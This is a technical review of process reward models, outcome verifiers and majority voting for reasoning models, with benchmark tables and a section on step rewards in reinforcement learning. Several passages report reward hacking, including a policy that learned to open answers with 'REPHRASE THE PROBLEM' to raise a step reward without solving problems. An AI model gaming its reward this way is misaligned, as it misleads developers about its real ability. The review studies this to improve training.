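Pessimistic verification gives each answer the average score of its solutions, minus a penalty that is larger for rare answers. The penalty is α × ln N / (n + 1), where N is the total number of solutions, n is the number that reached the answer, and α is 0.5. With 32 solutions, the penalty is 0.87 for an answer that appears once and 0.11 for one that appears 15 times. If scores run from 0 to 1, the answer that appears once needs an average score 0.76 higher to be chosen over the other.

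Each figure in the table is an average over 1,000 random draws from a fixed pool of solutions, which removes most of the luck in sampling. But each AIME test has only 30 problems, so a gain of 2.5 percentage points is three quarters of a problem.

The gain remained as the policy improved. The combined methods beat voting with distilled policies of every size tested, from 1.5B to 32B. The researchers also varied the strength of the 32B policy by cutting off its reasoning at lengths from zero to 16,000 tokens, and the gain remained at every length. The verifier had an advantage over Feng and colleagues' PRM because its training data included solutions from the same distilled models. It scored 32 solutions in 1.7 seconds, while generating them took about 24 minutes.

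*Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) found a similar pattern on the AIME competitions of 2024 to 2026 and on the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). Returning the solution with the highest ORM score often worked poorly, and weighting votes by the scores was more reliable.

*CLUE* (2025) judges solutions by the policy's internal activations instead of their text. For Nemotron-1.5B, a small reasoning model, voting among the 16 highest-scoring solutions solved 70.0% of AIME 2024, compared with 56.7% for voting among all 64. This difference of four problems suggests that a reasoning model's samples contain useful information that a plain vote misses. Neither study tests whether step labels help extract this information.

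### Choosing among first steps

A reasoning model can generate 32,000 tokens for one problem, but most open PRMs can process only about 4,000. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this limit by applying the PRM only to the opening of each solution.

They first checked how much a solution's opening affects its final answer. They split solutions by a 7B distilled model at the word "Alternatively", which often marks a change of approach, and made the model answer straight after the first part. When that early answer was wrong, the accuracy of the full solution was 40 points lower on average. They then gave the model a correct argument as its opening but changed the result by 1 or 10. The model reached the right answer 28.5% of the time, compared with 94.8% when the result was unchanged. Although reasoning models often correct themselves, a bad opening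 evidently still lowers their accuracy.

Liao and colleagues had a reasoning model write the first 512 tokens of 64 solutions, scored these openings with the Qwen team's 7B PRM, and had the model finish only the best 16 before taking a majority vote. They tested four models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 and GPQA. Compared with a majority vote among 64 full solutions, the method changed average accuracy by between −0.1 and +1.1 points and used over 70% fewer tokens.

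Most of that saving probably doesn't come from the PRM. A vote among 16 ordinary solutions would use 25% of the tokens, slightly fewer than the 28% or 29% that this method uses. In Feng and colleagues' results, each model solved only one fewer problem out of 78 when the vote was reduced from 64 solutions to 16. The PRM's contribution is whatever accuracy it adds to a 16-solution vote. It may add some, because Liao and colleagues report that openings longer than 512 tokens gave consistently better results than ordinary sampling with the 32B model.

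Step labels made little difference. When Liao and colleagues replaced the 7B PRM with a 72B PRM or a 72B ORM, accuracy hardly changed.

### Tests on newer models

In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) ran a test very similar to Feng and colleagues', using a newer and larger policy, Qwen3-235B, and 12 solutions per problem. (Liu was not part of the group that ran the model-size experiments.) The verifiers included the Qwen team's PRMs and AceMath-72B-RM, an ORM.

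| Selection method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 95.2% | 36.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 7B PRM | 92.8% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 29.3% |
| 72B PRM | 94.6% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 32.3% |
| 72B ORM | 95.6% | 56.7% | 36.7% | 30.3% |
| Pass@12 | 98.6% | 56.7% | 43.3% | 53.0% |

On the 560 mathematics problems, the 72B PRM solved one more than the vote and the ORM solved nine more, out of a possible gain of 26. The process-outcome gap is therefore slightly negative for this policy, though six of the ORM's nine extra problems come from AIME 2024.

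The AIME scores are strangely low. Majority voting solved 11 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, while QwQ-32B, an older and much smaller model, solved 26. Liu's prompt required numbered steps in a strict format, which may have kept the model from reasoning at length. If so, the solutions were closer to the short ones that PRMs are trained on, yet the PRM still barely improved the results overall.

Choosing among Qwen3-235B's solutions by its own ratings from 0 to 10 also did worse than a majority vote on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and GPQA. Liu got better results by having four different models each solve the problem once, then choosing the candidate whose answer most of them shared. This method matched or beat every trained verifier on all four tests, scoring 96.6% on MATH-500 and 56.7% on AIME 2024. Different models are less likely to make the same mistakes. The correlation between their errors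 was 0.47, compared with 0.68 for repeated samples from one model.

A good verifier could still improve the results of newer reasoning models. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on 120 competition problems from 2024 and 2025. A vote among 80 solutions reached 78.3%, while at least one of the 80 was correct on 91.7% of problems (pass@80), a difference of 16 problems. Choosing the solution with the highest average log-probability per token under the model reached 65.8%, worse than a single attempt. A verifier with access to the reference answers reached 89.2%, but those answers aren't available for new problems.

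As of December 2026, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 are nearly two years old and several generations behind the strongest models. The open Qwen3 models in these newer tests are also well behind the frontier. A frontier model would probably solve almost every AIME problem by voting, so repeating Feng and colleagues' experiment with one would require much harder problems.

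## Error detection in long and self-correcting solutions

The PRM that only tied with majority voting on solutions from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 was trained on short, direct solutions, while reasoning models write long, self-correcting ones. If this mismatch caused the tie, PRMs trained on long, self-correcting solutions should help strong policies again.

### Mistakes that the policy corrects

Suppose the policy in the class-average example had gone on to correct its mistake, identifying in step eight that step seven left out one of the two scores of 100, restoring the total of 2,520 in step nine, and giving the correct average, 84, in step ten. The first-error rule labels the first six steps "right" and the seventh "wrong". Some training sets drop the remaining steps and others mark them all wrong, so the PRM never learns what a successful correction looks like. Taking the minimum or the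 product of the step scores makes this worse, because the seventh step's low score keeps the whole solution's score low even after the correction.

The rule is still in use. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defends it by arguing that the steps after an error inherit that error, so there is no clear answer to whether each one is correct. Its PRM therefore predicts whether the solution so far contains an error. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) creates flawed training solutions by introducing one deliberate first error and continuing from it. The rule suits finished proofs, which a single uncorrected gap can spoil. But a PRM that follows it perfectly will also reject a solution that makes an error, corrects it, and reaches the right answer.

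When step labels come from continuations, a wrong step is labeled "right" if the completer recovers from it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a language model to check whether each successful continuation succeeded by explicitly revising the step. If it did, the success no longer counts in the step's favor.

### Scores for self-corrected solutions

Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, measured how much self-correction affects existing PRMs. They collected two sets of solutions with right answers, one in which every step was correct and one in which the policy made at least one mistake and corrected it. The table shows the share of solutions that each PRM accepted.

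| PRM | Error-free solutions | Self-corrected solutions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% | 10 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% | 34 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% | 52 |

Neither set contains a solution with a wrong answer, so a PRM that accepted everything would score 100% on both. The Qwen PRM is lenient. In a separate test on individual steps, it accepted 97% of the correct steps, but 37% of all the steps it accepted were wrong. Its small drop may therefore reflect leniency more than any ability to recognize a correction.

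Yang and colleagues propose two rules for labelling the steps after a mistake. Under "error propagation", a step that builds on the mistake is wrong. Under "error cessation", a step that corrects the mistake, or starts a sound new approach, is right. OpenAI's o1 model labelled steps by these rules, and human annotators agreed with 96.3% of its judgements, compared with 66.8% of GPT-4o's. Yang and colleagues trained a 7B PRM on o1's labels and tested it with a 7B policy that they had fine-tuned to write long, reflective solutions. Using best-of-64, the policy solved 81.6% of MATH-500 with the new PRM and 77.8% with the best of five other PRMs. On AIME 2024, it solved 8 of the 30 problems with either the new PRM or the best of the others.

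The new labelling rules seem to account for little of this improvement. Yang and colleagues also trained PRMs on long solutions under the old first-error rule. When both PRMs had the same number of labelled steps, they tied at 79.2% on MATH-500 with 64 solutions, and the new-rule PRM solved two more problems on AIME 2024. With 16 or 32 solutions, the old-rule PRM was slightly ahead on MATH-500. Labelling the steps after the first mistake does produce more training data per solution, but most of the improvement over older PRMs probably comes from training on long, reflective solutions.

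A harder test supports the idea that such training helps. Yang and colleagues sampled AIME 2024 solutions from a 1.5B distilled reasoning model and kept ten per problem, at most two of them correct. Their PRM picked a correct solution for 16 of the 30 problems, against 11 for the Qwen PRM and 8 or 9 for the other two. Random choice would average at most 6. They compared their PRM only with other PRMs, so the result doesn't show whether an ORM trained on the same long solutions would have done as well.

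### Four verifiers trained under one protocol

Lee and colleagues made that kind of comparison, although with ordinary policies. They trained an ORM and a PRM, each both as a classifier, which outputs a score directly, and as a generative verifier. All four had the same base model and the same pool of training solutions.

In mathematics, where the step labels came from human annotators (PRM800K), the results matched earlier work. With 16 solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the classifier PRM beat the classifier ORM. The generative verifiers beat both, with the outcome version slightly ahead.

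The results were different on MMLU-Pro, which has ten-choice questions in 14 domains, including law, history, engineering and mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated about 84,000 training solutions, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct labelled their steps. Lee and colleagues used the verifiers to choose among 16 solutions from each of five policies. The verifiers in the table have 14 billion parameters.

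| Policy | One solution | Majority voting | Classifier ORM | Classifier PRM | Generative ORM | Generative PRM | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 40.4% | 48.4% | 61.1% | 60.3% | 65.3% | 59.7% | 83.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.3% | 57.5% | 64.9% | 64.9% | 70.0% | 64.3% | 85.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.4% | 55.0% | 61.9% | 61.3% | 64.6% | 62.2% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0% | 62.5% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 70.1% | 67.4% | 84.2% |
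| Llama-3.1-70B | 65.9% | 72.0% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 76.0% | 73.8% | 90.2% |

The process-outcome gap for the classifiers stays between −0.8 and +0.5 points, so step labels give no clear advantage for either the weakest or the strongest policy. Among the generative verifiers, the ORM leads by 2.2 to 5.6 points.

All four verifiers help less as the policy improves. The classifier PRM's gain over majority voting falls from 12.0 points to 0.6, and the generative ORM's from 16.9 to 4.0. Limited room for improvement can't explain all of the drop. Pass@16 is 18.2 points above majority voting for both Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B (though lucky guesses inflate it for both), yet the classifier PRM gained 6.3 points with the first and 0.6 with the second. The classifier PRM was worse at identifying the stronger policy's good solutions. One likely cause is that its step labels came from Llama-3.1-70B itself,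 and a model may well miss mistakes in another model's solutions that it also makes in its own.

Noisy labels probably contributed too. When Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of PRM800K's labels, the classifier PRM's accuracy fell sharply, while the generative PRM was more robust. But the generative PRM's checks of long solutions rarely pass the filter that keeps only checks matching the step labels. On MMLU-Pro the filter kept 28% of the solutions, mostly short ones, compared with 51% for the generative ORM. In engineering it kept 13.5%. Relabelling the steps with a stronger model raised the overall share to 44% but improved accuracy by only 0.6 points, so it isn't clear how much of the deficit the filter explains.

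The generative ORM is also the slowest of the four. It took about 0.057 seconds per solution, over 100 times as long as either classifier.

### Why errors may grow with length

Lee and colleagues also argue mathematically that PRMs get worse as solutions get longer. Under the first-error rule, a solution is right only if every step is right. Its probability of being right is therefore the product of all the u_t, where u_t is the true probability that step t is right given that the earlier steps are. A PRM estimates each u_t and multiplies the estimates, so on a log scale, the error in its final score is the sum of its errors on the individual steps.

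Each step's error has a systematic part and a random part. The theorem makes three assumptions about the random parts:

- their variance, averaged over the T steps, is at least σ²;
- errors more than k steps apart are uncorrelated, and closer ones have a covariance of at least −ρ, which limits how far they can cancel out;
- σ² is greater than 2kρ.

The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariances. There are at most kT pairs of nearby steps, so the variance of the total is at least σ²T − 2kρT. The expected squared error is at least this large, so it grows at least in proportion to T. With σ² = 0.04 and independent errors (invented figures), the typical error in the log score is at least 0.63 after 10 steps, which puts the PRM's estimate off by a factor of about 1.9. After 40 steps, the error is at least 1.26, a factor of about 3.5. For a generative PRM, the randomness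 of the written checks adds more variance at every step.

The theorem shows that an ORM's expected squared error stays below a bound that doesn't depend on solution length. But this follows almost directly from the assumption that the variance of the ORM's error doesn't depend on length. The ORM has to score the same long solution, and the proof gives no reason why that shouldn't get harder as solutions get longer. The half about PRMs is more informative, although it assumes that the PRM multiplies its step scores, whereas Lee and colleagues used the minimum in their main experiments. It also assumes that all earlier steps are correct if the last one is, which rules out self-corrected solutions, so the theorem describes a separate problem from self-correction.

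A larger error in the score doesn't always change which solution ranks highest. A single step that a PRM scores at 0.01 lowers the log score by 4.6, much more than the typical error of 1.26 in the 40-step example. Noise of this size matters most when the flaw is subtle and the PRM lowers the step's score only slightly.

The experiments only partly support the theorem. Lee and colleagues sorted MMLU-Pro solutions into eight groups by length, from 1–2 steps to 14–162, and found that the PRMs fell well behind the ORMs at telling right solutions from wrong ones as length increased. They also correlated each verifier's gain over majority voting with the average solution length in each domain. The correlation was −0.61 for the generative PRM, −0.06 for the classifier PRM, 0.32 for the classifier ORM and 0.40 for the generative ORM. With 14 domains, a correlation must have a magnitude of at least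 about 0.53 to be statistically significant, and only the generative PRM's correlation is.

To test self-correction, Lee and colleagues took the solutions in ProcessBench that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer (15.3% of the benchmark). PRMs were especially bad at accepting these solutions. Moving from a 1.5B to a 7B base model improved the ORMs but made the PRMs worse, perhaps because a larger PRM learns the first-error rule more thoroughly. The ORMs' scores dropped a lot when the intermediate steps were swapped for steps from other solutions, so they were not simply recognizing a familiar answer.

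This test counts a solution as a recovery even if it reaches the right answer by luck. Some of these solutions probably never correct their mistake and reach the right answer anyway, like the face-mask solution in the 2022 study. ProcessBench's own scoring rewards a PRM for finding the wrong step in such a solution, but this test penalizes the PRM for it.

### Steady accuracy on long solutions

The best evidence on the solutions of actual reasoning models suggests the opposite about length. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, built a benchmark called DeltaBench from 1,236 solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The problems cover mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The solutions average 4,418 tokens. He and colleagues divided them into sections, about 16 per solution,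 and annotators with advanced degrees labelled the sections one at a time. A verifier has to find every section that contains an error.

PRMs were about equally accurate on short and long solutions. General language models prompted to act as critics did well on solutions of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens and clearly worse on those of 4,000 to 7,000. He and colleagues attribute the difference to PRMs scoring one section at a time, while critics have to process the whole solution at once.

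This is compatible with a PRM error that grows with length, because DeltaBench measures accuracy per section and the theorem assumes a constant error per step. Suppose a PRM wrongly flags 3% of correct sections at any length. A correct solution then has a 14% chance of at least one false alarm if it has 5 sections, 39% if it has 16 and 78% if it has 50. The PRM judges individual sections equally well at every length, but its lowest section score becomes less useful for judging the whole solution as the number of sections grows.

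The two studies also used different cutoffs. Lee and colleagues counted a solution as accepted if its score exceeded 0.5. He and colleagues flagged a section if its score was more than one standard deviation below that PRM's average on the benchmark, which hides any general tendency to score long reasoning too low. He and colleagues' critics also had a harder task than an ORM, because they had to list all the faulty sections without being trained to do so. Lee and colleagues' ORMs were trained to give a simpler verdict, and most of the solutions they judged were far shorter than those in DeltaBench. Neither study shows that a trained ORM stays accurate over thousands of tokens.

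The PRMs' steadiness is less impressive given how few errors they found. The best PRM, the Qwen team's 7B model, had an F1 score of 29.2 out of 100, and the 72B version scored 26.4. GPT-4 Turbo, the best critic, reached 40.8. The 7B PRM gave its lowest score to a faulty section in about half of the solutions. He et al. had selected solutions that were likely to contain errors.

DeltaBench's annotators judged about 68% of the reflections in its solutions, where the model re-examines its own work, to be useless. *First Try Matters* (2025), a study of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks, concluded that training on data rich in reflection helped mainly by making the first attempt right more often, not by teaching models to correct mistakes. If successful corrections are as uncommon as these results suggest, the first-error rule will cause a PRM to reject fewer good solutions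 than the rule's poor fit with reasoning models suggests. But useless reflections still lengthen a solution, and each extra section is another chance of a false alarm.

### Step verifiers that write out their checks

A stronger verifier might overcome these problems, and two projects from April 2025 built PRMs that reason before they judge. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained ThinkPRM from distilled reasoning models. They had QwQ-32B-Preview write step-by-step checks of PRM800K solutions and kept 1,000 whose verdicts matched the human labels. This used about 8,000 step labels, compared with 712,000 for their baseline classifier PRM. ThinkPRM still scored up to 8 points higher on the two hardest parts of ProcessBench. In beam search with Llama-3.2-3B as the policy, it beat the classifier by about 5 points on a 100-problem sample of MATH-500.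 It helped most on the harder problems.

Khalifa and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing training checks for a 1.5B verifier, and their result seems to conflict with that of Lee and colleagues. The verifier guided beam search much better when trained on checks chosen for correct step verdicts than on checks chosen only for a correct final verdict, even though the second set had almost twice as many examples. The results may differ because beam search needs reliable scores for unfinished solutions, which step labels directly train a verifier to give, while Lee and colleagues tested only the choice among finished solutions.

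Neither ThinkPRM's training nor its tests address self-correction, however. The instructions for writing the checks told the model to stop at the first wrong step. Khalifa and colleagues also noticed "step label interference": once ThinkPRM judges a step wrong, it becomes more likely to judge later steps wrong too. This reproduces the first-error assumption in the verifier's own checks. The experiments did not include an ORM, and their strongest policy was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model.

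Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, had the verifier write and run code to check each step. Their 7B model scored 75.2 on ProcessBench with one check per step and 80.5 when it averaged eight, compared with 78.3 for the Qwen team's 72B classifier PRM. Most of the improvement came from the written reasoning, and the code added one or two points. GenPRM also keeps the first-error rule. If none of the continuations from a step reach the right answer, it scores all later steps zero.

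OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model without any step-level training, did better still, scoring 87.9 on ProcessBench when prompted to find the first mistake. But on DeltaBench's longer solutions it scored only 19.9, below GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Skill at checking short solutions evidently did not carry over to long ones in the models of that period.

Zhao and colleagues also used GenPRM to guide revision rather than to choose among samples. GenPRM criticized the steps it judged wrong, and the policy revised its solution. After three rounds, Gemma-3-12B's average accuracy on four mathematics tests rose from 48.9% to 55.4%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 42.4% to 47.5%. When the policies criticized themselves, Gemma's accuracy rose 1.9 points and Qwen's fell 1.0. The stronger policy gained slightly more from GenPRM's criticism, but two policies are too few to establish a trend.

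Better step-checking may still help a stronger policy less. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey with its own experiments, compared PRMs' ProcessBench scores with the accuracy they produced in test-time search. On the mathematics problems, the Skywork 7B PRM scored 47.2 and the Math-Shepherd PRM scored 23.4. Using the better PRM raised accuracy by 10 to 13 points for a Mistral policy that was near 40%, but by only 1 to 4 points for a Qwen policy that was already near 79%.

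### PRMs trained on long reasoning

*ReasonFlux-PRM* addresses the mismatch between PRMs and reasoning models. A model such as DeepSeek-R1 writes a long thinking trace, then a short, orderly final response. To test whether existing PRMs could pick good training examples from such outputs, the researchers had each PRM choose 1,000 from a pool of 59,000, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on each selection.

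| How the 1,000 examples were chosen | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 16.7% | 68.4% |
| Math-Shepherd PRM, from the thinking traces | 13.3% | 67.8% |
| Qwen 7B PRM, from the thinking traces | 26.7% | 73.2% |
| Qwen 72B PRM, from the thinking traces | 33.3% | 77.0% |
| Qwen 72B PRM, from the final responses | 36.7% | 77.8% |
| By people | 33.3% | 78.8% |

The researchers conclude that existing PRMs can't judge thinking traces reliably. The table supports this for the older PRMs, but the 72B PRM came within two points of the human selection on MATH-500 and matched it on AIME 2024. When it scored the final responses instead of the traces, it gained one AIME problem and four MATH-500 problems. This effect is small, but it agrees with the previous section's finding that a whole-solution verifier did better when it read only the final write-up.

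They trained their own PRM on 10,000 outputs with thinking traces. The training reward for a step combines how closely it resembles the matching part of the final response, how sound GPT-4o judges it to be, and how well it follows from the previous step. The reward does not automatically mark every step after the first mistake as wrong, so a solution that corrects an error can still score well. But a sensible attempt that the model later abandons will score low on resemblance to the final response, which is partly why the researchers added GPT-4o's judgement. They report an average improvement of 6.3% when the 7B version selects among solutions.

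*Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) instead uses a generative PRM to score whole thoughts. Each thought can span several steps, so a mistake and its correction may be scored together. The paper uses these scores as rewards to train a reasoning model.

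## Step rewards in reinforcement learning

In the comparisons so far, the verifier chose among solutions or guided a search. In reinforcement learning, its scores change the policy itself, and step rewards must be compared with a stronger baseline. Training problems in mathematics usually come with known answers, so a program can check every final answer exactly and the outcome reward needs no ORM. A PRM, whose scores are sometimes wrong, has to improve training beyond what this reliable check achieves alone.

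### How rewards change the policy

Most of the studies below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. The policy writes a group of solutions to one problem, and each solution gets a reward, typically 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A solution's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update makes every token of a solution more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

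Suppose the policy writes eight solutions to the class-average problem and two are right. The right solutions have an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If a wrong solution contains the slip in step seven, the update penalizes its six sound steps as much as the faulty one. This credit-assignment problem averages out over many samples, because sound steps appear more often in right solutions, but that can take a lot of training. Step rewards can give each step its own advantage, so that the update makes the first six steps more likely and the seventh less likely.

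GRPO also learns nothing from the rewards when all the solutions in a group get the same reward. With eight solutions per group, this happens 66% of the time if the policy solves the problem 5% or 95% of the time, and less than 1% of the time if it solves it half the time. The policy has little left to learn from a problem it always solves, but step rewards could help a lot on one it always fails. In a fixed training set, a stronger policy should have fewer problems that it always fails, so step rewards would help less.

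Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, measured how common these failures are. On MATH, every attempt failed for 45.6% of training problems with a 1.5B policy and 41.7% with a 7B policy. On DAPO-MATH, a harder collection, the figures were 82.9% and 79.2%. The choice of training problems mattered much more than policy size.

### Why DeepSeek dropped process reward models

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on one of the reasoning models that Feng and colleagues tested, describes a training run without step rewards. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a precursor of R1, directly from its V3 base model with GRPO, sampling 16 solutions per question. Programs checked the final answers to mathematics problems and ran code against test cases, and a second reward of equal weight encouraged the required format. Accuracy on AIME 2024, with one attempt per problem, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during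 training.

DeepSeek had tried PRMs early in the development of R1. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history from the report, lists the difficulties:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as a single step.
- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.
- A learned step reward leads to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without solving more problems, and the PRM then needs retraining.

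The last objection also applies to learned outcome rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* rejects them for reasoning tasks for the same reason, and adds that retraining the reward models takes a lot of compute and complicates training. For general requests, which have no answer to check, DeepSeek did use learned rewards for helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of the final training stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

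This account shows that a policy with a reliable answer check can become very strong without step rewards. It doesn't show how much a PRM would have added, since it gives no accuracy figures for the failed attempts. It also covers only one family of policies, so it can't separate the effect of the policy's strength from that of the answer check. Inexperience is an unlikely explanation for the failure, because Peiyi Wang, first author of *Math-Shepherd*, also worked on R1.

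### Rewarding progress

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argued that earlier step rewards measured the wrong thing. Automatically trained PRMs had improved on outcome rewards by only 1–2% in reinforcement learning.

Many of those PRMs estimate the value of a partial solution, meaning the chance that a policy will finish it correctly. Setlur and colleagues instead reward progress, which is the value after a step minus the value before it. In their example, one partial solution has a value of 0.60 and another 0.30. Judged by value, a step that lowers the first to 0.55 still scores higher than a step that raises the second to 0.50.

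Rewarding value can also reward steps that make no progress. A policy trained with the value under a strong policy as its step reward learned to begin its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", because a strong policy can still succeed after a harmless restatement. Asked how many ways there are to choose a committee of 4 from 25 people, the trained policy restated the question, set up the right formula and answered 104,005, when the correct answer is 12,650. A progress reward would give no credit for the restatement.

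Rewarding a step for raising the policy's own chance of success doesn't help, because the outcome reward already pushes each step, on average, in proportion to that progress. Adding it again makes the update larger without changing its direction. Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress by the chance of success of a second policy, which they call a prover. If the prover succeeds from every step, or fails from every step, its chance of success is the same after good and bad steps.

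The right helper depends on the policy's strength. Suppose the helper makes four attempts from each partial solution and succeeds if any of them is right. If a weak policy finishes correctly 5% of the time after one step and 10% after another, the helper succeeds 19% and 34% of the time, so the gap between the steps triples. If a strong policy finishes correctly 80% and 90% of the time, the helper succeeds more than 99.8% of the time from both, and the gap almost disappears. A strong policy may therefore need a helper no better than itself, or even a weaker one.

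Setlur and colleagues support this with a theorem. Let P be a step's progress under the policy and H its progress under the helper. The policy gets the sum of the two as its reward, and γ is a small learning rate. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in the conference version of *Rewarding Progress*, state that one update improves the policy's average value by at least

cγ × (average variance of H + average of H × P),

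where c is a positive constant and the variance is taken over the steps the policy might write next. The helper should therefore separate the policy's steps clearly and should not disagree too much with the policy about which are good. Nothing in the bound requires the helper to be the stronger of the two.

However, the proof in the 2024 version appears to reverse a sign. A direct calculation gives a different first term. The update multiplies the probability q of each step by exp(γ(P + H)) and rescales, which for small γ changes q by about γq(P + H − average H). The gain in value is the sum of these changes, each multiplied by P. Since P averages zero over the policy's own steps, the gain comes to

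γ × (average variance of P + average of H × P).

The outcome reward alone would produce the first part, so the helper contributes only the second. A helper adds nothing if it separates steps sharply but its judgements are unrelated to the policy's own chances. The main intuition still holds because H × P is larger when the helper's judgements vary more and agree better with the policy's chances, and a weak helper can have both properties. The calculation also assumes that P is known exactly during training. In practice, P is estimated from a few attempts, so step rewards may help by reducing noise, which neither formula measures.

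Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 policies of 2B and 9B parameters on MATH, then trained them with reinforcement learning, using either an exact answer check alone or the same check plus progress rewards. Adding progress rewards improved final accuracy by more than 7 points for both policies. These runs gained 11 points at 2B and 15 at 9B over the policies before reinforcement learning. The 2B policy matched the outcome-only run's accuracy with about a sixth of the training, and the 9B result was similar. The gain from step rewards did not shrink with the stronger policy, although neither policy is strong by current standards, with plotted accuracies for the 2B policy roughly between 15% and 25%.

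The 2B model was the best helper for both policies. Each policy became stronger than its helper within a few updates, but the fixed step rewards remained effective. However, the helper only supplied labels for training the verifier. The verifier was a 9B model in every case, so the 2B policy learned from a verifier more than four times its size.

The sixfold saving does not include the work of building the verifier. For each policy, Setlur and colleagues labelled over 300,000 partial solutions by generating about 20 continuations of each, or roughly six million continuations. The 2B training run used about 320,000 solutions (10,000 updates on batches of 32). The saving is therefore real only for someone who already has the verifier or can reuse it many times.

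They also used the progress scores for beam search with 2B, 9B and 27B policies. Compared with best-of-N using an ORM, search improved accuracy by about 10 points for the 2B and 9B policies and 8 points for the 27B policy. The compute saving fell from 5 times at 2B to 2 times at 9B and 1.5 times at 27B. Another passage gives larger savings, which also fall at 27B. For the 27B policy, a 9B helper worked better than a 27B one.

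### Step rewards from outcome labels

PRIME, a 2025 method, gets step rewards without step labels. It builds on a result in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which uses a language model as the verifier. The verifier's score for a whole solution is the log of the ratio of the probability it assigns to the text to the probability a fixed reference model assigns. Training uses only outcome labels to raise this score for correct solutions and lower it for wrong ones.

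A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log ratio between the verifier and the reference model is a sum with one term per token. A step's reward is the sum of its tokens' terms. It is +0.69 if the verifier assigns the step twice the probability that the reference model does, and −0.69 if it assigns half. Adding Math-Shepherd step labels to the training did not improve results further, which supports the earlier criticism that such labels mostly repeat information about outcomes.

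According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME trains this verifier alongside the policy, on the same batches of solutions and with the same answer checks. This addresses two of DeepSeek's objections, because nobody has to define a step and the verifier keeps up with the policy as it improves. The policy can still learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes between updates.

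### Adding a process reward model to an answer check

*PRPO* (Ding, Lv and colleagues, January 2026) combined the Qwen team's 7B PRM with an exact answer check. PRPO splits each solution into up to six segments at points where the policy was most uncertain about the next token. The PRM scores each segment between 0 and 1, and PRPO subtracts 0.5 and divides by 0.289, the standard deviation of a uniform distribution on that range. It then adds the solution's outcome reward minus the group's average.

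Suppose correct solutions get a reward of +1 and wrong ones −1, and two out of eight are correct. The average reward is −0.5, so a correct solution adds 1.5 to the advantage of each of its segments, and a wrong one adds −0.5. A segment that the PRM scores at 0.9 has a step advantage of 1.38, so in a wrong solution its total advantage is 0.88, and training reinforces it despite the wrong answer. A segment scored at 0.1 has a step advantage of −1.38, so in a correct solution its total is 0.12, and training barely reinforces it.

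Ding and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math policies on MATH and tested them on MATH-500. Before training, the 1.5B policy solved 49.8% of the problems and the 7B policy 55.4%. The table compares PRPO with two other ways of using the same PRM. PURE assigns credit by the lowest step score rather than the sum of the scores, so that scoring errors do not accumulate.

| Training reward | 1.5B policy | Gain | 7B policy | Gain |
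|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check only (GRPO) | 61.2% | – | 69.8% | – |
| Check plus average step score | 64.0% | 2.8 | 71.0% | 1.2 |
| PURE | 64.2% | 3.0 | 71.4% | 1.6 |
| PRPO | 64.4% | 3.2 | 72.0% | 2.2 |
| PRPO plus average step score | 66.0% | 4.8 | 70.6% | 0.8 |

All four methods gained less with the 7B policy, which fits the disputed claim. But PRPO's gains were 16 problems out of 500 with the weaker policy and 11 with the 7B policy, and it removed almost the same share of errors in each case, 8% and 7%. The PRM also added 34 seconds to a 47-second training step, so an outcome-only run with the same compute could have trained for many more steps.

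The results depended heavily on how the segments were chosen. The 1.5B policy reached only 29.8% with segments of equal length and 2.4% with random ones. When Ding and colleagues trained the 7B policy on step rewards alone, its answers shrank to meaningless fragments. They suggest that mildly negative rewards on many early tokens outweigh a positive reward at a later step, so the policy learns to stop before reaching it.

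*VeriGate*, from May 2026, uses the PRM only when the answer check doesn't distinguish between the solutions in a group. If a group contains both right and wrong solutions, training is ordinary GRPO. If all of them are wrong, each step gets the sum of the PRM scores for that step and all later ones, standardized across the group. The policies were Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5B and 7B parameters.

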